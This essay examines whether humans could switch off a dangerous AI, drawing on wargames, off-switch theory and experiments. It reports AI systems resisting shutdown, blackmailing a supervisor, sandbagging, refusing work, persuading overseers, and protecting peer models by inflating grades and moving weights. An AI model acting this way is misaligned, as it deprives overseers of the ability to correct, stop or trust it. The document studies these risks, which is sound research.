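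Shutdown works in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario on which the Washington game was based. OpenBrain finds out that Agent-4, the strongest AI it has built, is misaligned, and switches it off. The company is stopping its own model, so it does not need months of diplomacy first. It also has time to stop, because Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine its competitors three to nine months behind. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. A company with so small a lead would probably lose it by switching off its best model for more than a month, which makes the decision to stop harder even when the evidence is the same. Both scenarios are written stories, so neither counts as a game that the humans won.

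### Who controls the computers

Humans won a game that began with a determined US government. One participant played both this game and a later version in which China was the determined party. In each, the government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expects it to be in reality.

In the first game, the United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily. In the second game, China would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance through AI. The other players acted as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

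The participant attributes the difference to each country's bargaining position. If talks had failed in the first game, the United States could have resumed the race and would probably have won, at some risk of an AI takeover. China had no such alternative, so it would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, the United States had the same advantage and did not want to stop. China could take more care over safety and put all its resources into catching up in computing power, but it had nothing to offer a leading country that didn't care about the risk.

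A country's share of computing power also limits what it can achieve alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing and China has 15%. If the United States switches off everything it controls, 25% is left, but if China does the same, 85% is left, most of it in the country that is ahead. So China met the second condition, a decision to stop, but could not meet the third, because its orders did not reach the machines that mattered most.

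China also had little time. The second game started about nine months before superintelligence, so any treaty had to be negotiated, signed and put into effect in that time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early, and wanted to play again to see whether China could win.

The Americans had their own reasons to stop but missed them. Their AI was strongly inclined to seek power within some ethical limits. The companies tested mainly for outrageous behaviour, which these limits ruled out, so they found nothing wrong. The first condition therefore failed in the country whose decision counted.

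Even a correct warning might not have led to a shutdown, because the AIs had become so persuasive. Past a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. A President deciding whether to switch off an AI would then be taking advice from that AI, or from another with an interest in the decision.

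Persuasion could also undermine corrigibility, which means that an AI system does not work against its operators when they correct it or switch it off. The participant described how a misaligned AI could faithfully obey its specification, the document in which an AI company sets out how its models should behave, while persuading people to rewrite it to suit the AI's own values. The off switch would still work, but the people in charge of it would no longer want to use it. The participant was unsure whether real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the exercise. Another player came away from a game struck by how strongly people were drawn towards trusting the AIs and accepting that everyone was doomed if that trust was misplaced.

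The second game also included conventional missile strikes on data centres, which destroyed much of the world's computing power, but the AIs still won. The strikes made new chips more valuable. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add four a month, a month's output equals 4% of the total. After strikes that destroy 80 units, the same output equals 20% of what is left, and the factories can replace everything lost in 20 months. Whoever controls the factories can therefore undo much of the shutdown, so keeping an AI off would require controlling chip production as well as data centres.

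In this game, about five groups of AIs held roughly 90% of the world's computing, money and access to powerful people, although the organisers tried to represent the many separate AIs that ordinary people and companies would run. Such AIs can have different goals even when they share the same weights, because they follow different instructions. One of the five groups started with 20% of the AI population and at one point had slightly more than half. Stopping the five groups would have removed nearly all of the AIs' power and would have been easier than tracking down millions of instances. During a power struggle inside a US company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions.

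Comparing two games cannot isolate the effect of America's determination, because the AI's goals are chosen at random and a milder AI in the first game could explain part of the humans' easy win. The argument about leverage is stronger than the results because it depends on who owns the computers, not on the dice.

A pause can also fail with no AI working against it. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the exercise that 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. Over four rounds and three hours, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports while China built up its own production. A brief agreement to pause AI collapsed, and by the last round the two countries seemed to be heading for a world war. Every run that Sentient Futures organised ended in this kind of escalation, including one with the original AI Futures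 rules. The Warsaw players were mainly concerned with animals, so the game shows little about how hard governments would try to save such an agreement.

In the same game, vegan employees at a major AI company caused a small shutdown by going on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly. Then the United States announced that it had developed AGI, which made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. Staff who know how to stop the machines can carry out a shutdown order or refuse to keep the machines running, but only while the company still needs them.

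### AIs that refused to continue

The AI Futures Project does not appear to have published how often the humans win. It says that most games end with superintelligence, which is sometimes aligned with human intentions and sometimes not. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate into a third world war. Readers cannot work out a win rate from the published accounts, because players may be more likely to write about a dramatic defeat than an uneventful success.

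In some games, the AIs themselves slowed AI development. In one, misaligned AIs refused to build far more capable successors because they did not think they could control them, and no human had to order a halt. Relying on this would be risky, because an AI may expect that if it holds back, a competitor's AI will go ahead, much as human companies do now. An AI might also convince itself that its methods for controlling a successor were good enough.

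In another game, the AI was aligned, but the other players did not know that. Whenever the Western governments tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The players were horrified and assumed that it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI. The players had misunderstood why it was sandbagging, and shutting it down would have removed a system that was trying to protect them.

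In a third game, an American AI stopped helping to build more capable systems after the Trump administration took over its company. It demanded that people it trusted be put in charge, but was still willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. One player later explained that the AI wanted humanity to flourish and did not trust the company's new leaders to want the same. The player considered the game unrealistic because it had started with an optimistic mix of AI values. Refusing to work is different from resisting shutdown, and the leaders could presumably have switched the AI off. They would then have lost its help in the race with China, so the condition in doubt was the sixth, that people can bear the loss.

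### Fifty seconds to cancel a missile launch

An exercise at Harvard in 2018 tested human reactions on a much shorter timescale, apparently by accident. Russia Matters' *Red Horizon* (2018) advertised a one-day crisis game for 1 December about the collapse of North Korea's ruling dynasty. In the scenario, Chinese forces have moved in, and generals in command of nuclear weapons are rumoured to be defecting. The announcement did not mention AI. Up to 70 participants play in four teams representing the United States, China, Russia and NATO. Dozens of specialists operate the simulated weapons and communications.

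*Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center, which hosts the game, reports that the American team's monitoring system crashed that afternoon and the game's AI software took over the American side without the team's knowledge. The software's goal was to win, so it prepared a nuclear first strike on Russia and China. When an analyst restarted the computer, missile paths covered the screen, American submarines were surfacing to launch and a clock was counting down from 50 seconds.

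Nobody could recall a missile after launch, so the specialist at the controls had to cancel every weapon around the world individually. He finished with about five seconds left, according to Will Weinfield, a participant. The other three teams learned of the incident only at the final debriefing.

The shutdown succeeded because the early steps took almost no time. A large red clock showed the danger, everyone agreed on what to do, and the man who could do it was in the room. In the essay, the team turns to him with 30 to 40 seconds left, which suggests he needed 25 to 35 seconds to cancel the launches. At that speed, he would have used up his remaining time if there had been about a fifth more weapons, or if the team had briefly argued about whether the countdown was real or had to telephone someone in another building.

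The team was also lucky in its opponent. The specialist cancelled the software's orders one by one, and the essay doesn't mention the software trying to reissue them. If the software could have repeated each order as soon as he cancelled it, nobody using a mouse could have kept up, and the team would have had to cut the software's access to the weapons within the same 50 seconds.

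## What a wargame can and cannot prove about shutdown

When players in a well-run wargame fail to switch off an AI, the result can support the claims that such a failure is possible and that people in office would make a certain mistake. It cannot show how likely failure is, no matter how often people play the game.

### Three different claims

A game only has to produce an idea that survives later checking to show that something is possible. *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) retells an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling. During an exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel as people had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene, which aircraft can use. Anyone could check the fuel supply, even though the invasion was imaginary. The Washington game in which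 a worldwide shutdown missed a few computers is useful in the same way. People who doubt the rest of the story can still ask how governments would find every machine able to run a large model.

Games can also reveal human mistakes, because the players' decisions are real even though the crisis is not. Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that the orders and messages passing between players can be treated much like experimental data. In one homeland security game Rubel describes, a state's emergency agency had expected federal help simply to arrive, but discovered that it had to make a formal request. RAND's players similarly found that they had no list of systems to disconnect. The quality of such evidence depends on how closely the players match the people who would hold those posts in a real crisis. PolicyEd,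 an educational site of the Hoover Institution, lists that match among the qualities of a good analytic game.

Likelihood is different. Rubel calls the knowledge from wargames "indicative", meaning that it can point to possibilities and to links between cause and effect, and he says that a game can never truly predict. Parson likewise puts prediction and hypothesis testing out of reach. The reason is easiest to see in a formula:

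chance that a shutdown fails = the sum, over all situations, of (chance of the situation × chance of failure in that situation)

A wargame's designers choose its starting situation, so the results can't be used to estimate how often that situation would arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that players fail in 80% of games that start after an AI has copied itself and in 10% of games that start before. If 5% of real emergencies begin after copying, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 14%. If half of them do, the same game results give a rate of 45%. The 80% and 10% figures also depend on someone's decisions about what the AI could do.

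Treating a wargame's outcome as proof can be dangerous. Parson cites a US Air Force wargame whose director concluded that the United States could use nuclear weapons on selected military targets and force concessions from the Soviet Union without starting a general nuclear war.

In another 1996 work, the chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?", Parson compared four uses of games. According to *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007), a blog post summarising the chapter, he thought games were mostly unsuitable as experiments because nobody can repeat a complex one under controlled conditions. He thought they were best at prompting new ideas and showed promise for combining knowledge from different fields. He was doubtful about using them to teach decision-makers what a problem is like, since this assumes the designers already know.

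### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about a race to build advanced AI. Teaching is one of its main purposes, but it also provides the best available record of whether players will stop. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

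Four teams usually represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn stands for two years. In each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its AI research without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then works out the results. The most advanced systems in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys one, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

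In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the option of waiting. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Many of these players knew the risks well, and players representing companies had often spent earlier turns telling governments how important safety was. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources cheated.

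Stopping earlier worked better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before AGI often prevented a catastrophe, although they think such caution may be less realistic. Players sometimes agreed to stop while the dangerous system was still some way off, but never at the last step.

This bears on the second condition for a shutdown, that someone with authority decides to stop the system. However, the teams were deciding whether to launch a system, not whether to switch off a running one. Stopping a running system would be harder because customers would depend on it, but easier if it had already done visible damage.

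Zero delays in so many games is less conclusive than it sounds. If the choice came up in 40 independent games and teams delayed 7% of the time, all 40 would pass without a delay only about once in 18 attempts, so the true rate would probably be lower than 7%. But the games were not independent, because the same three people facilitated them, compared notes, and found players mostly by word of mouth. Teams also often reached the most advanced AI in the final turn, when waiting could no longer pay off, whereas a real company would still exist the following year and could benefit from having waited.

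The three facilitators, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the study, filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and would like other teams to build and run their own games for comparison.

### Sources of error, and the defenders' replies

Some of a wargame's results reflect its designers' assumptions. Intelligence Rising assumes that companies will race ahead unless governments act early, and its facilitators observed companies outpacing governments in most games. This shows how rarely players escaped the default, but it cannot show that the default is right. The teams' refusal to wait is better evidence, because the facilitator offered them that option.

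Every exercise has to assume something, and it can still be a good test of what follows, as a fire drill is of the stairs. But people who cite the result should mention the assumption too. Rubel imagines two naval games in which several ships of one type sink. In the first, the umpires are testing the ships' defences. In the second, they sink the ships on purpose to see how commanders handle the reports. Anyone who just adds up the losses will wrongly conclude that both games exposed a weakness in the ships. The AI's escape in RAND's scenario served the same purpose as the deliberate sinkings, which was to give the players something to respond to.

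The facilitator's rulings are a second problem. Rubel distinguishes games that follow fixed rules from games in which umpires decide what happens. He argues that umpired games are good at finding defects in plans but cannot show "who would win". In Intelligence Rising, facilitators varied in how they decided whether an advanced AI was safe. Fixed rules would not solve this, because nobody has the data to write an accurate table of what a superintelligence can do. Designers would have to guess before the game instead of facilitators guessing during it. Designers do not always exaggerate, however. Intelligence Rising's designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, to challenge the players, and the faster version turned out to be closer to reality than their own forecasts.

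The choice of players also affects what the games can show. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, and the published breakdown of the other groups has no category for governments. People who already worry about AI should be quicker than most to stop it, so if even they would not wait, this bias makes that finding stronger. The same reasoning does not apply to other findings. For example, players tended to portray China as careful about safety, but most players were European or American and may have been acting out their own beliefs about Chinese leaders.

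Most wargames run only once, and repeating them helps less than it seems to. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more often it came up in different games. The same senior experts kept attending and making the same comments, so the organisation was partly counting the same opinions again. Parson adds that the vividness of games makes players too confident in what they have learned, but also that leaders draw confident lessons from history and their own careers, which are tiny samples too. There are no real cases of catastrophic loss of control to study instead, but a game can at least be replayed under different conditions, and a critical discussion afterwards can expose conclusions that depended on one odd event.

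In these wargames, a script or a person plays the AI, rather than a real AI system. Games may understate the danger because a person is probably a weaker strategist than a superintelligence, as Adler acknowledged. They may also overstate it, because a person playing the AI can hack a power grid just by announcing it, if the facilitator agrees, while a real system would have to find a flaw and make the attack work.

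Finally, players take risks that they would not take in office. Rubel says this is because no lives are at stake, no subordinate is there to protest, and nothing happens after the last move. In Cold War games, players on the American side often left amphibious forces exposed and lost them. A player might therefore order a nationwide blackout that a real President would refuse, or gamble on leaving a dangerous AI running, so a game could overstate or understate how readily a President would order a shutdown.

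People who dismiss a wargame because they think they would have stayed calm and shut the system down are making a prediction they have not tested, even in a game. They may overestimate both their composure and their tools. A game can easily make shutdown look simpler than it is, because players are usually rested, sit in the same room, and can order a shutdown in one sentence. In a real emergency, the person with authority may be asleep, and the switch may never have been used.

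Rubel saw this happen in a Naval War College game in 2000. Its directors pressed the small group playing the national leadership to decide quickly, which allowed the commanders below them to strike first and win a crushing victory. The official assessment credited the victory to fast, networked command. Rubel thought this conclusion was invalid because no real leadership would have decided so fast. An exercise on shutdown that skips the argument over whether to act would have the same flaw.

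Sponsors can also ignore correct warnings from a game. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy played through its plan, and someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones. The planners did not order extra searches in the direction such an attack would come from, and the ambush happened. PolicyEd adds that some organisations have changed a game's rules to influence its outcome, or leaked results that helped their cause.

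### A drone simulation that never took place

The best-known simulation of an AI resisting its operator never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone ordered to destroy anti-aircraft missiles while a human operator had the final say on each strike. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Hamilton said the AI had learned in training to value destroying missiles, so it attacked the operator who kept forbidding strikes. In his account, when its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

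The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary, and extracts spread on social media and in the press. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish where it began. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) reported that people kept sharing the original version after the correction.

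Hamilton still called the story a "plausible outcome", and it is possible, because a program that earns points only for destroying missiles would gain by silencing whoever cancels its strikes. But the word "simulation" made readers think that someone had built the system and watched it do this. Even a real simulation would mainly have revealed a flaw in one scoring system, not how often AI systems attack their operators.

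Anyone who cites an exercise second-hand should therefore find the organisers' own report and check who decided what the AI did. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), from a wargaming working group, lists honest and complete reporting among the minimum requirements for a valid game. A thrilling story from an undocumented game should count as very weak evidence.

### How to test shutdown itself

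A better test would start before the AI has spread, run in real time and have a technical team play the AI. A developer could copy part of its network, isolate the copy and add a dummy file as large as a model's weights. The security specialists playing the AI would have an AI agent's normal access, and would try to send the file to an outside machine or keep a program running after the order to stop. The staff on duty would respond with their usual alerts, telephones and procedures.

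Whether the file arrived would determine who won, so no facilitator would have to decide. The organisers would record when staff detected the problem, decided to act and finished the shutdown, and compare those times with how long the copying took. Afterwards they would restart the network and watch for anything that came back.

The exercise must come as a surprise, because staff who know that an attack is coming will stop everything at the first alarm. In June 2026, by contrast, the OpenAI staff on call saw a warning and let the test continue. The organisers should therefore mix in harmless alarms and penalise needless shutdowns, for example by counting the customers who would have lost service. Some runs should happen at night, with the people who have real authority taking the calls.

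Twenty successful shutdowns in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, and that figure would apply only to the specialists who took part and the methods they used. A failed shutdown would be more informative than a successful one, because if human specialists can beat the shutdown, a more capable AI probably could too. If the specialists lose, it may be because they were not good enough.

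Nobody can rehearse a worldwide shutdown in this way, but governments could test parts of one. For example, they could phone the operators of a hundred data centres without warning and time how long it takes to reach someone who could cut the power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also recommend narrower games about specific risks. They note that a full-scale wargame can take a year or longer to plan, while AI keeps changing, so a series of small drills may be more useful than one large exercise.

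## Whether an AI would act to stop its own shutdown

The AI in Adler's game put its own survival first because a dice roll gave it that priority, and specialists who play an AI in a drill resist shutdown because the organisers ask them to. A real AI system might stop when told to. Theorists have argued since at least 2008 that a capable system might not, and more recently researchers have tested real models to find out.

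### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", a line that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the classic reason to doubt this would work. He argued that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, because surviving helps it do whatever else it is trying to do.

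In a passage that Conitzer quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would try to prevent its own shutdown "given more or less any definite objective". His example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot fails if somebody switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent one would disable its off switch to complete the task. Russell thinks the same holds for a machine told to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

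In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that some subgoals, such as survival and money, help an agent achieve many different final goals in many different situations. This thesis is now known as instrumental convergence. Hastings-Woodhouse stresses in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (2024) that none of this requires an AI to be conscious or to want things as people do. Words like "want" and "prefer" are shorthand for what the system's choices tend towards.

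In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the argument because an AI may have several goals at once. Staying on helps it fetch the coffee, but if it also cares about doing as people ask, resisting shutdown works against that goal, and the argument doesn't establish which goal would outweigh the other. People worry most about cases in which an AI is about to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin a great many goals, so an AI that understood what it was about to do would often have a reason to stop.

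In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to work out how common the incentive to avoid shutdown would be. They assume that training settles how an AI behaves in familiar situations but leaves open what it values in new ones, with every possibility equally likely. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation, swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the AI could keep returning to gives an equally likely goal under which a patient AI would avoid shutdown. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% when there are nine such states.

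Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned something about theft. Likewise, a model that has obeyed many requests to stop should tend to obey in a new setting. He makes a related objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that counting the goals that would make an agent behave badly reveals little about what a particular agent will do. This seems right about today's models, which plainly carry lessons from one setting to another. Only experiments can settle how reliably they will carry over obedience to requests to stop.

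### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a kind of AI that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure whether the human would like the result of an action it is considering. It can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

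Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. The human knows which it is. The robot's three options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting a human decide who never makes mistakes: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best for this robot because the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. If the human presses the off switch, the robot learns that its plan was bad, and it has no reason to carry out a bad plan.

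Real people make mistakes. If the human errs at rate *e*, a good action gets through with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting is better than acting at once only if the human's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. If the human pressed the switch at random, *e* would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth 1, so the robot would do better to ignore them.

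The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers as long as the human errs less often than the robot's best guess would. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan therefore defers only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

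But an AI that takes a small chance of disaster seriously can be very confident and still have good reason to let people stop it. If a bad action would be worth −1,000 instead of −10, a robot that is 99% sure should still not act at once, because acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −0.1. Waiting is worth 9.9 − 19.9*e*, which is positive until the human is wrong almost half the time.

An AI with no idea what people want is useless, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, past a certain point, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less valuable. They also mention that the human's decision is the robot's only way to learn more in their game, a limitation that becomes more serious as AI improves. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and decide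 for itself. If it could check its plans with fewer mistakes than people make, it would have little reason to wait for them.

### When the AI's beliefs are wrong

The robot in the game defers because its designers gave it the right goal and the right uncertainty about how to reach it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens if the designers made a mistake. In his example, there is a 10% chance that the AI's values contain an error as simple as a plus sign where there should be a minus. In half of those cases, the faulty AI does damage worth 50, whatever the human recommends. The expected loss is 0.05 × 50, or 2.5, which exceeds the 2 that anyone can gain at most in the game. Letting the human order a shutdown does not reduce this loss, because the faulty AI does not detect the error and its values give it no reason to obey.

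Carey then makes obedience automatic, so that the AI shuts down on command regardless of its values. The human can now act cautiously and get 0.9 on average, but the loss returns if the AI can avoid situations where it would receive the order. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes even the working version shut itself off, which is worth nothing. A subtler fix gives it exactly the reward it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button puts the AI at a slight disadvantage, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

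People want an off switch mainly for when everything else has gone wrong. A switch that works only if the programmers got the AI's values right would fail in those cases, which is why Carey calls the earlier theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described a corrigible AI as one that accepts correction and shutdown, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' control as the system changes. They tried to adjust an AI's goals so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave normally. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best produced an AI that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

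In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that help explain why it is so hard to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, never tries to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose an agent has no objection to tampering with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards. It will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers the future in which it keeps running, and it will try to press the button itself if it prefers the future in which it is off. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

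The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate its shutdown button, as Thornley notes in the abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*. For example, suppose an AI values its first day of running at 1 and each later day at 90% of the day before. The total is 10, so it would give up as much as 10 to keep the button unpressed. If it values each day at 99.9% of the day before, the total is 1,000. Developers want agents that can work towards distant goals, so they are selecting for this kind of patience.

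Thorstad replies that a request to stop changes the situation. His dog, for example, picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. An AI that receives an urgent order to stop learns that somebody thinks it is about to do harm, and if it cares about people's wishes, it is no longer indifferent to defying the order. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an AI to dislike tampering. Thorstad answers that this would be necessary only for an AI already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore a warning. His case is good for AIs that broadly share human concerns, but it offers little reassurance about Carey's faulty AI, which is the one people would most need to stop.

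Thornley's own remedy is to train agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and care only about doing well within whatever time they get. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents this way in simple grid games. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, and chose between lengths more or less at random. Thorstad objects that such agents would achieve less. If an agent could collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent would choose the long game, while an agent that picks at random would average about 50. Work often benefits from more time, but an agent trained this way would be indifferent to getting it.

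### An AI that wants to be switched off

Another proposal is to make shutdown the AI's main goal, with useful work as a secondary goal if it can't shut itself down. Conitzer develops this idea, which earlier writers, including Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, had also explored. The AI's developers put the off button behind a barrier just strong enough to hold a harmless system. A weak AI can't reach the button, so it does its work, while one capable enough to be dangerous gets through the barrier and turns itself off.

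Much could still go wrong. The AI might find some destructive way to make sure it stays off, or create other AIs to keep it off. It might delay its shutdown while it rearranges the world to suit the plan. Modern language models absorb many goals in training, so a model that had learned always to finish its assignments might complete the secondary task first, by drastic means if necessary. Conitzer also imagines an AI that works well for years, until people depend on it completely, and then finds a way to reach the button.

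People are another weak point. If a valuable system kept switching itself off, its developers would be tempted to strengthen the barrier around the off button and try again, until the system could no longer reach it in time. Conitzer's attempted proof assumes that developers foresee every dangerous capability, test a system that can reach the button before they build a dangerous one, get the AI to press it at once, and then stop building stronger systems. That last step takes restraint, which the players of Intelligence Rising never showed when offered the chance to wait.

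### Palisade's tests and the dispute over instructions

The best-known experiment on shutdown resistance comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues first reported it in 2025. According to Thorstad, they asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

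The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction about how to respond. When they were instructed to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the instruction made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when it was instructed that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

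Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which order to follow. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they describe a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. Looking around first counted as a failure, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

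| What the model was told | Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

Each condition had 1,000 runs. In the last three, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning suggested why the early versions failed. In a third of the failures with no advance instruction, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Gemini failed less often once it had been warned, but the same possibility came up in 89% of those failures. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the setup offers little evidence of a survival drive, although they expected that resistance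 might return in a modified version.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and that they too think the models resist because of something like a drive to complete the task. They point out that some of the models they tested still resisted when told to put shutdown before all other instructions. They also think that finding a prompt that removes a behaviour shows little, because there are so many possible prompts that somebody can nearly always find one, whereas their own result appeared on about the second thing they tried.

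Both sides largely agree about the cause but differ over how much it matters. The coffee robot has no survival drive either, and resists shutdown in order to finish its task. These models seem to have done the same, and they all stopped when there was no task left to finish. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one participant argued that an AI could rediscover the value of staying on with every new assignment, and so be dangerous without any lasting wish to survive. A defender of the DeepMind interpretation replied that if a goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also contain a rule that shutdown comes first.

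That rule is less dependable than it sounds. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, treats even the firmest instruction as just one of the things a model weighs. Grok 4's 72% is a fair example of this.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 4 fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. In a variant, Anthropic gave several models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement had the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail. A few wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted the description of the replacement.

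But a DeepMind team reported in March 2026 that such results came largely from prompts stressing the importance of the goal, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Without that language, which businesses almost never use, the risk fell to nearly zero. This is hard to reconcile fully with Anthropic's variant. The safest reading is that small changes to a scenario can greatly affect these rates, so no single percentage describes how a model would behave in general.

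### Models that protected other models

Around the end of March 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published a study of whether AI models would act to stop another model's shutdown. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Chinese open-weight models, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. As Kahn describes it, each model worked for a fictional AI company, where it had to grade another model or manage the files containing that model's weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the tested model to prevent this, and Dawn Song, who led the research, says the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing the task.

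All seven models protected another model at significant rates. Some inflated its grades, interfered with its shutdown or moved its weights to another server, and some behaved honestly only when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a model it had previously worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more openly, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and sometimes trying to talk the user out of it.

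The models also treated their own shutdown differently when they knew of another model. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it didn't. All seven models were somewhat protective even of models that had been uncooperative, though less so than of trusted partners.

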